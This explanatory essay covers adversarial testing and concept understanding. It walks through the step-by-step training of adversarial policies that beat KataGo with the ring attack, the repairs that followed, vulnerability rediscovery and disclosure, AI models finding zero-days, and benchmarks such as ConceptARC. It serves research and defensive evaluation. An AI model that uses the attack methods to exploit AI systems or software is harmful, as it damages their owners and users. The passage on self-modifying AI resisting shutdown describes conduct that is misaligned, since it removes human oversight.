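A person who wants a system to fail can look for a difficult case instead of waiting for one to come up, and can then present it to the system as often as she likes. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform against her.

Most faults are useless to an adversary. The parcel program overcharges for parcels of exactly 2.00 kg, which gives nobody a reason to send more of them. But suppose it charged £4 instead of £7 for a parcel of exactly 7.77 kg. If weights are spread evenly up to 10 kg in steps of 10 grams, one parcel in 1,000 has this weight, and the mistake costs the company an average of 0.3 pence per parcel. A shop that learns of it can add 2.77 kg of sand to every 5 kg order and save £3 each time. The fault is then an exploitable weakness, because someone can trigger it deliberately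 for a gain that is worth the money and effort. If the sand cost £5 per box, the program would still be wrong, but the shop would lose money by exploiting it.

### The average and the worst case

Let p(x) be the probability that situation x arises in ordinary use (the operational profile), and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The failure rate that matters to ordinary users is the average:

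average failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over all situations x

An adversary ignores p and picks the situations herself. If A is the set of situations that she can find and bring about with the means she has, the owner has to worry about

worst-case failure rate = max f(x), over the situations x in A

The adversary loses nothing by using the worst situation every time, since no mixture of situations in A has a higher failure rate. If situations also differ in what she gains from a failure, g(x), and what she gives up to use them, c(x), she will choose the one with the largest value of f(x) · g(x) − c(x), and leave the system alone if this is negative for all of them.

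A system's failure rate can be close to zero in ordinary use and 100% under attack. Suppose a ticket machine prints a free ticket for anyone who enters one particular 16-digit code, which a programmer added for testing and forgot to remove. Anyone who knows the code gets a free ticket every time. But if customers typed in a million random codes a day, one of them would hit it about once in 27 million years, so no test based on the operational profile would find it.

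Whether the code belongs to A depends on the adversary. A passenger can't guess it, but the programmer and anyone who has read the program know it. If one of them posts it online, the worst-case failure rate for ordinary passengers rises from almost 0 to 1, even though the machine hasn't changed.

### What the adversary can reach

A tester who plays the adversary therefore has to decide how much access the adversary has and how many attempts to allow. A thief with a stolen bank card and three guesses at its four-digit PIN has a 0.03% chance of success, but with unlimited guesses he is certain to succeed. A gang with 10,000 stolen cards and three guesses at each will get into about three accounts, which may be enough if the gang doesn't care whose accounts they are.

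The rule for stopping also differs. A tester who wants confidence in the system fixes the number of cases in advance. An adversary stops when she has found one weakness worth exploiting, or when she expects further searching to take more effort than it is worth. The defender has to keep looking after finding one weakness, because the adversary may find another.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an economic study of the search for software flaws, repeats an argument that a defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent even one break-in. In a simple model, a product has 10,000 weaknesses, all equally hard to find. The defenders find and repair 1,000 of them, while an adversary, searching independently, has time to find one. Although the defenders have done a thousand times as much work, there is only a 10% chance that they have already repaired the one she finds.

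The model is too pessimistic if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. Testers and adversaries will then tend to find the easy ones first, so each repair is more likely to hinder an adversary. Researchers can measure how often different people find the same flaw.

### Beating KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to enclose territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it played far better than any human and had learned the game by playing against itself.

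They allowed themselves what they call grey-box access. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position they liked, but could not see the numbers inside it. KataGo also stayed fixed, so it didn't learn from its defeats. During a game, their attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They trained it as follows:

1. Give the attacker a neural network with random weights, so that it doesn't start out as a copy of KataGo.
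2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves.
3. When it looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. (A program that trains against itself can assume that its opponent thinks as it does.)
4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version or let KataGo search further ahead.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Human players would normally agree to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, but the computer rules KataGo was trained on count them. One could therefore blame the rule for deciding the winner as much as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a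 rule against passing too early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

They trained another attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often it doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. The table gives results against KataGo without the patch. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search through possible continuations.

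| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With the patch, the attacker still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level at which it is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching further helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home equipment. The attacker's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

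The attacker built by Wang and colleagues plays poor Go. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, which suggests that it has found a specific weakness in KataGo. If it had won by playing better, Wang and colleagues would probably not have called it an attack, since they would only have built a stronger player.

People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. By comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a head start of two stones and beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He had studied the program for months, and said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of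 beating it consistently with that head start. The two players faced different versions of KataGo, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the weakness helps someone who exploits it.

An adversary doesn't need access to the system she wants to beat, because she can practise on a public program and then attack a private one. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players using the ring attack have since beaten both programs and several others.

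Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Those three years of ordinary use had shown how strong it was on average, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

### Repairs that stop the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version won all 50 test games against the old attacker with only 32 visits per move. That result gives a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the old attacker's long-run success rate. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the original compute, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo now had 4,096 visits per move. The 6% limit was valid only for the old attacker, and an adversary can change the attack.

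*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was adding attack positions to KataGo's training, which its developers had continued to do in the later versions used for the test. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training an attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was a Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

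| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
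| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the three defences produced a program that no attacker can reliably beat, but they look better as ways to increase the computing an attack requires. Although the separately trained attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computing used to train its opponent, it posed almost no threat once KataGo searched further ahead. That might be enough protection for an owner whose adversaries have small budgets, but not where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

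To a human player, the various rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to learn each variant separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore such strange positions. They also found that repairing a known weakness takes less computing than finding the next one. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences.

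*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more promising result for a network that combines the two designs. The network reduced the ring attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%, but the paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work. Given how KataGo's early repairs fared, a freshly trained attacker could succeed much more often. The KataGo project was training transformer models by September 2026, but after the experiment with the vision transformer, the change of design alone is little reason to expect that the weakness has gone.

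### Who else knows about a flaw

Bieger and colleagues mention designers and adversaries together when they explain why people test for weaknesses. In software security, both often look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider manipulate the computer running the program. For example, a program that expects a picture but doesn't check the file type may accept a harmful program instead. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability.

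Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, but they compete with other buyers. According to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the maker, sometimes far more. A finder who sells a flaw also can't be sure that no one else has found it. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years, until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other.

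To see how common this is, Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. They found that 12.7% had reports from at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, probably in part because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has repaired it.

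Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND found a much lower rate in a collection of more than 200 zero-days. CyberScoop reports their estimate that a given secret flaw has a 5.7% chance each year of being found and disclosed by somebody else. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) adds that about a quarter survived for ten years or more and another quarter for less than 18 months, and that severe flaws did not become known sooner than minor ones.

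At 5.7% a year, fewer than one flaw in 200 would come to light in a month. Of the Chrome flaws in the other study, about one in 15 had a second finder within that time. The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to makers and treated Google's automated fuzzing system as one of the finders. Many of these finders probably use similar tools and find similar flaws. The RAND collection consists of flaws that somebody thought worth keeping. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also counts only flaws that others both discover and disclose, so its rate leaves out rivals who find a flaw and keep quiet.

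A defender cannot tell from either rate how likely a repair is to thwart a particular adversary, since repairs help mainly against adversaries who search for flaws the way the defenders do. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can combine several minor or awkward flaws into a working exploit, while a less capable group has to wait for one it can use immediately.

### Telling the maker, telling the world

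A government that finds a flaw can tell the maker or keep it secret for spying and police work. Suppose keeping it secret for a year is worth V, the chance that somebody hostile finds it in that year is r, and the resulting harm would be H. On this crude calculation, secrecy is worthwhile if V > r · H. If r is 5.7%, V has to exceed only about an eighteenth of H, but if r is 20%, V has to exceed a fifth. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, US agencies following the VEP, their process for making this choice, in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. The article also counts the labour of building an exploit, and the operational secrets that disclosure may reveal, among the drawbacks of telling the maker.

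The inequality doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The agency gets V, while H falls on everyone who uses the software, most of whom will never know that anybody made the choice. The agency also can't easily estimate r from the published rates, because the rivals it most needs to know about keep their discoveries secret.

Publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, and lets other makers check their own products for the same mistake. It also puts pressure on the maker to repair it. In the 1990s, researchers frustrated by slow repairs set up public mailing lists for flaws. The main argument against publishing is that people who could never have found the flaw themselves can then use it against everyone who hasn't installed a repair. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and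 publishes the details later, normally after a repair is available.

Wang and colleagues published their code and many of the games, and gave KataGo's developer game records for training. The developers used positions from the attack to strengthen the program, while players learned from the published attack how to beat other Go programs. Publishing it risked little more than some lost games of Go. With software that runs hospitals, it seems right to let the maker fix a weakness before testers publish it, provided that the maker can't delay publication forever.

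### Searches by AI models

The 2017 numbers date from when skilled people did most of the searching. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strikingly good at computer security. Anthropic (2026) said that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software.

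Anthropic has a stake in such numbers, and outsiders could check few of them at first. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, so the company withheld the details. The repairs to Firefox are better evidence, since its maker, Mozilla, had to decide that each one was worth making. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that 271 fixes in the April release came from Mythos Preview, more than twenty times Mozilla's monthly average.

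Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could look for flaws in important software first. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried less about the model finding flaws than about it turning them into usable parts of an attack and joining these parts into a complete one. A flaw that is too much trouble to exploit is only a fault, but a tool that can exploit it with little effort can turn thousands of such faults into exploitable weaknesses without changing the software. In the RAND collection, the median time to develop an exploit was 22 days.

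When weaknesses become easy to find, defenders benefit only as fast as they can repair them. According to a daily.dev summary of its April post, Anthropic thinks attackers may have the advantage during the transition but defenders will benefit more in the long run. That seems plausible for a browser with a large staff and automatic updates, but less plausible for a device whose maker has gone out of business.

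AI models will probably also make rediscovery more common. If two parties run the same model on the same program, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw secret because people used to rediscover only 5.7% of flaws a year may therefore be relying on an outdated figure.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a company hires a team to break into its system, and the team fails. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the team was to succeed if there was a way in. Call this chance d. If the company thought beforehand that there was an even chance of an exploitable weakness, the probability after the failed search is

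(1 − d) / (2 − d)

The probability falls from 50% to about 17% if d is 80%, but only to 47% if d is 10%. A report that testers found nothing is therefore hard to use if it gives no idea of d. It should at least state who searched, what access they had, how long they spent and what they were allowed to try.

The company can estimate d by planting weaknesses. If the team finds 16 out of 20, d is about 80% for weaknesses of that kind, though the real ones may be better hidden. When searches do find something, the company can estimate how many weaknesses remain by comparing the lists of two teams. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first one found. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 30, and the two teams together have found 25. This assumes that the teams search independently and that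 all the weaknesses are equally hard to find. If both teams are good at finding the same easy kind, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

An unclaimed bounty is another sort of failed search. If a company has offered $100,000 for a certain kind of flaw and nobody has claimed it in a year, finding one may cost more than that. But somebody may have found one and sold it to a higher bidder.

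Searchers also get better, so a failed search becomes weaker evidence over time that a system is secure. Opus 4.6 found hundreds of bugs in open-source software that decades of human review had missed, and in March 2026 Mozilla released fixes for flaws the model had found. A tester who then concluded that AI models could find little more in Firefox would have had to change her mind in April.

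## Testing whether a learner has understood a concept

A school teaches a child percentages so that she can later handle discounts, mortgages and election results that nobody in the classroom can foresee. One purpose of testing, which Bieger and colleagues treat as separate in their 2017 paper, is to ensure that a learner has understood a concept "so that we can trust it will use it correctly in the future".

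Testing for the other purposes requires some idea of the situations the system will meet. A tester who estimates a failure rate needs an operational profile, and one who looks for faults needs a guess about where they are. Testing for understanding seems to avoid this requirement, because a learner with an accurate idea of percentages should get a new kind of problem right for the same reason that it got the old ones right. Such a test is therefore attractive for systems that will meet situations nobody can list in advance.

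A tester sees only the learner's behaviour, so she has to infer from its right answers that it has the concept, and from this that its later answers will also be right. The first inference fails if the learner has some other way of getting the answers.

### A horse that seemed to add

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to add, read, work out the day of the week for a given date and recognise musical notes. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), a scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test him. Pfungst did most of his experiments in two versions, one where the questioner knew the answer and one where he didn't.

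To test addition, the horse's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number into his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum with the answer known to both of them. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reports these results:

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number shown to the horse | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
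| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Hans also had to see the questioner. In trials with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and in only two of 35 trials when he certainly couldn't. Pfungst eventually found that people were signalling to Hans with their movements. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without meaning to, and he stopped. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted to 20, Hans tapped 20.

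Von Osten's own experiments had loopholes. The first blinders he supplied were so small that in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of these right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which makes the horse appear to answer correctly about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner.

More questions from people who knew the answers would only have confirmed the 98%. Pfungst learned more by asking what else could produce the right taps and then removing it. He concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. The trials show convincingly that Hans was not calculating when he answered. They are weaker evidence that he could not have learned to, since a horse that can succeed by watching the questioner's head has no reason to try counting. Either way, nobody could rely on him to work out a sum,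 because he needed a questioner who already knew the answer.

### Four tests on one circuit

A tester can't foresee every way a learner might pass a test without understanding, so it helps to look for several signs of understanding. Bieger and Thórisson propose four in their 2017 paper *Evaluating Understanding*. A learner that understands something should be able to predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. They treat understanding as a matter of degree, which depends on how accurately the learner's models capture the thing's parts and the relations between them. A learner may know how the thing affects its surroundings without knowing how it works inside, or the reverse.

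One example is a full adder with delays, a circuit that adds three binary digits, A, B and C. Output X is the last digit of the sum and output Y is the carry. If exactly two inputs are 1, for instance, X is 0 and Y is 1. One gate compares A with B and gives 1 if they differ. A second gate compares this result with C in the same way to produce X. Suppose the first gate's result takes two seconds to reach the second gate, C takes three, and the second gate's output takes one more second to reach X. Then X depends on the values of A and B three seconds ago and the value of C four seconds ago.

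In a prediction test, the tester might say that all three inputs have been off for a while, then C comes on and stays on, and ask when X changes. The answer is four seconds later. A learner that replies "at once" may not know about the delays, or may think the question is about an ideal adder. The tester can find out more by asking about one part, such as when C's change reaches the second gate. Bieger and Thórisson recommend working through the circuit part by part like this, because a wrong answer about the whole adder doesn't show which part the learner has misunderstood.

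Answers to questions that ask for the cause of an effect are harder to judge. If X is 1 after the inputs have been steady for some time, four of the eight input settings could have caused it. A learner with a perfect model may still fail because it can't reason from effects to causes, or can report only one possibility. The tester can avoid the second problem by adding that Y is also 1, which leaves only the setting with all three inputs on.

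For a goal test, the learner controls A and B, watches C, and is asked to make X equal 1 at the tenth second without ever having A and B on together. (This slightly simplifies the task in the paper.) The learner should look at C at the sixth second. If C is off, it should switch on either A or B at the seventh second, and if C is on, it should leave both off. A learner that always switches on A will succeed about half the time if C varies at random, so one success is weak evidence that a learner has understood the concept. Always switching on A would succeed in all ten trials only about once in a thousand sets of ten trials.

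A learner may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding. If C took only one second to reach the second gate, the learner would have to set A and B before it could see the value of C that mattered, and nobody could succeed reliably. A learner may also succeed without understanding, by picking up the right habit through trial and error. To check for this, the tester can change a delay, tell the learner the new value and see whether it adjusts at the first attempt. Bieger and Thórisson similarly suggest asking a tennis player how she would play in microgravity.

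An explanation has to pick out what matters. If A has been on for an hour, B comes on, and Y comes on a little later, a good answer to "why did Y come on?" is that B came on. A printout of the state of every wire would contain this fact but wouldn't explain anything. A learner that fails this test may understand the adder but lack the words to explain it, or may talk about transistors when the tester wanted to hear about gates. A learner that passes may be reciting, so the tester should ask follow-up questions at other levels of detail. When Bieger and Thórisson wrote, hardly any AI system could explain anything. Language models now explain so fluently that a tester probably learns less from this test than from the other three.

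In a re-creation test, the learner has to build the adder from parts. A learner that fails may still know how an adder behaves, but not how it works inside. The test also has to provide sufficient parts. Nobody can build an adder from AND and OR gates alone, because switching on an input of such a circuit never switches off an output, and output X has to switch off when a second input comes on.

The verdict can also be wrong. The usual full adder combines two carry signals with an OR gate. A learner that has run out of OR gates might use an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. This works once the signals have settled, because the two carries are then never both 1. A tester who checks the circuit against the textbook diagram would mark it wrong, though the substitution may be the best evidence of understanding in the exam.

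Bieger and Thórisson accept that a learner without understanding could pass some of these tests, but they think such a learner is unlikely to pass all four. That seems right as long as the tests don't share a loophole, such as an examiner who gives away the answers.

Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, also prefer a series of probes to a single exam, because a system that passes one test often fails when the question changes slightly. But they think a machine can establish its understanding only through natural language, which is too strong. A learner that adjusts to a new delay at the first attempt gives good evidence of understanding without using language, and fluent language is the easiest thing for a model without understanding to produce.

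### Pressure tests for systems that keep learning

A learner that passes a test may later change, especially if it can modify itself. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), a set of slides for an AI safety workshop, proposes raising such a system from "baby beginnings" and conducting "many pressure tests over time". The tests are meant to both check and develop the system's understanding of its constraints, above all ethical ones.

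The slides don't define a pressure test, but it is presumably a task in which breaking a constraint would help the learner succeed. With the adder, the tester could ask the learner to turn on Y while C stays off. This requires having A and B on together, which the rules forbid. A learner that has understood the rule should decline or report that the task is impossible.

Tests need repeating because damage can build up between them. Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of spoiling the learner's grasp of a constraint. The chance that this has happened at least once is just under 10% after ten modifications without a test, and 63% after 100. Steunebrink also wants each modification to be small and reversible, so that the system can undo one that turns out badly. He sees it as an advantage that nobody has to prove beforehand that a change is safe.

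One weakness is that experience shows only how a change works in the situations that have come up so far. If the tester keeps using the same test, the learner may also learn to pass it without learning the constraint. Steunebrink adds that the system's values must be stable before it can stop people from switching it off, because a failed test is of little use after that.

### How many questions an exam needs

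Learning theory can explain when schools should trust short exams. Goldman and Kearns (1995) studied the teaching dimension, the number of well-chosen examples needed to teach even the hardest concept in a known class. An examiner can use such examples as questions to check that a learner has the right concept, if she knows which class the learner's concept belongs to.

Suppose the learner should accept every whole number from 12 to 100 and reject those from 0 to 11. The number of questions the examiner needs depends on which other rules the learner might be using.

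| What the learner's concept could be | Numbers the examiner must ask about |
|---|---|
| Everything from some threshold upwards | 2 (11 and 12) |
| Any unbroken range of numbers | 3 (11, 12 and 100) |
| A threshold with at most one exception anywhere | All 101 |
| Any set of numbers at all | All 101 |

If the concept must be a threshold, a learner that rejects 11 and accepts 12 can be using only one threshold, so its other 99 answers follow. The same goes for any threshold inside the range. If the concept may be any set, no answer determines any other. A short exam also fails if the concept may be a threshold rule with a single exception, because the exception could be at any number the examiner leaves out.

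*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to exams for people. It defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions on which any human misunderstanding of the concept would lead to at least one wrong answer. The set can be small because people go wrong in regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Similarly, some children always subtract the smaller digit from the larger. They get 58 − 32 right but answer 26 instead of 14 for 52 − 38, so a teacher who knows about this mistake needs only one well-chosen problem to find it.

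A short exam relies on knowing how the learners who take it go wrong. Giving a school exam to a language model is justified if the model can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. Otherwise the model may pass without understanding the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

### Puzzles built around a concept

Concept-based evaluation, which researchers proposed in 2022, tests a system on many different uses of one concept instead of on a mixture of unrelated problems. The researchers tried it on two sets of puzzles. One is RAVEN, inspired by Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test. The other is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the static predecessor of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid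 of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a set of puzzles simpler than those in the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). They cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. Early language models did badly on them. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse than humans, and that the version that could see images did worse than the one that read the grids as text.

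Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right from text, compared with 73% for people looking at pictures. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule as well as the grid, to find out whether they were using the intended rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the code numbers are arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong grid.

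When o3 could also use a programming tool, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were also unintended, the human figure would be about 26%. The models also read numbers where people saw colours, so they had more opportunity to base a rule on the numbers. The rule a model stated may not be the one it used, although the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

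With pictures instead of text, the models made the opposite mistake. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Marking only the grids would have overestimated its grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were text and underestimated it when they were pictures.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also recognise examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit texts so that they did or did not fit the concept.

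The models failed on about 40% of the examples they had to produce and 40% of the edits. They gave wrong answers to about 27% of the yes-or-no questions that tested whether they could recognise examples. The published rate for these questions is 55%, on a scale where 100% means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

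To test whether the models were consistent, the researchers asked each one to judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, did so in no more than 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still got 39% of its examples and 52% of its edits wrong, so inconsistency can't fully explain these errors.

One can object that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. Instead, they looked at samples of the models' failures and judged that a person who understood the concept would not have made them. Their formal definition of understanding is also very demanding, since a single wrong answer shows that a model lacks the concept. By that standard, a person who has miscounted a syllable even once does not understand haiku. Even so, the high error rates are a serious problem for anyone who takes a model's good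 definition of a concept as a sign that it understands the concept.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, carried the idea over to ARC and to newer models. A model sees the example grids and then has to use the rule in five ways, each in a separate conversation:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that does
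- repair a pair that doesn't
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

| Model | Ordinary ARC puzzles solved | Passed all five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing all five uses 58% of the time. Kimi solved the fewest ordinary puzzles but did about as well as Claude on the wider test, so the ordinary score is a poor guide to which models can use a rule flexibly. On 50 newly written tasks, no model passed all five uses more than 8% of the time.

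Some of this drop is expected, because a model that passed each of five tests 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared giving it five more tests of different kinds with giving it five more of one kind. The different kinds exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and the single kind in 20.2%. Without the test that asks for a new pair, which gave noisy results, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. Much of the gap between uses may therefore come from ordinary unreliability, which a tester could find by repeating the same kind of question.

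The researchers also report that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. They looked at cases where a model's program had passed the puzzle's own examples but the model's answer to another test was wrong. The program and the answer agreed in only 21% of these cases. Low agreement is partly expected, because a program that captures the rule will disagree with every wrong answer. But the result does show that most of these mistakes didn't come from consistently applying a slightly wrong rule.

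It is also unclear how well people would do. For each of the 50 new tasks, the team required only that at least one colleague other than the task's author could produce the ordinary output grid. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra were not tested.

### Rules with holes in them

If a learner either has a rule or lacks it, it should get all the questions about that rule right or nearly all of them wrong. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) can check this in *ConceptARC at Scale* because their generator produces as many test grids per puzzle as they like. They made 1,600 new puzzles about the 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids.

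The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles and all ten on 23%, so on about 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids but not all. If it had mastered some rules completely and the others not at all, it would have solved all ten grids on 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest. If it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles and at least one on practically all of them.

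This could happen if three examples left the rule unclear. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every puzzle by hand to prevent this. On at least 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so stronger models may do better. The models did worst on counting, ordering and comparing objects, and best on concepts such as "center" that depend on positions in the grid.

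The researchers also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity inside Qwen3.5-27B than puzzles about the same concept. The model may have useful abstractions that don't match the ones its examiners chose. But this is only a correlation, and nobody has changed the activity to see whether the answers change with it.

Other results from 2026 suggest that the abilities to learn a rule, state it and use it do not always occur together. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 models applied a visual rule almost perfectly when they were given it. But ten of the 16 scored only 46% to 69% when they had to work out the rule from a few examples, even with the pictures described correctly in words.

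*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models understand what other people know and believe. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to predict or judge what the character did. On a second set, the gap between these two tasks was at most 8.5 percentage points for the models tested, and on a third, one model was better at predicting or judging behaviour than at identifying states of mind. Asking the questions differently closed part of the gap. The 27.5% score therefore depends on those stories and that way of asking, as well as on the model.

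A model can also know a concept and still fail to notice that somebody else's definition is wrong. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes tests in which models had to spot definitions with a crucial phrase missing. One of the terms was demand paging, which means loading parts of a program into memory only when the program needs them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition of it while supplying the missing part in its own reasoning. In 78 cases, both models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. Many human readers would probably fill in the gap too, which is a proofreading mistake but poor evidence that they don't know what demand paging is.

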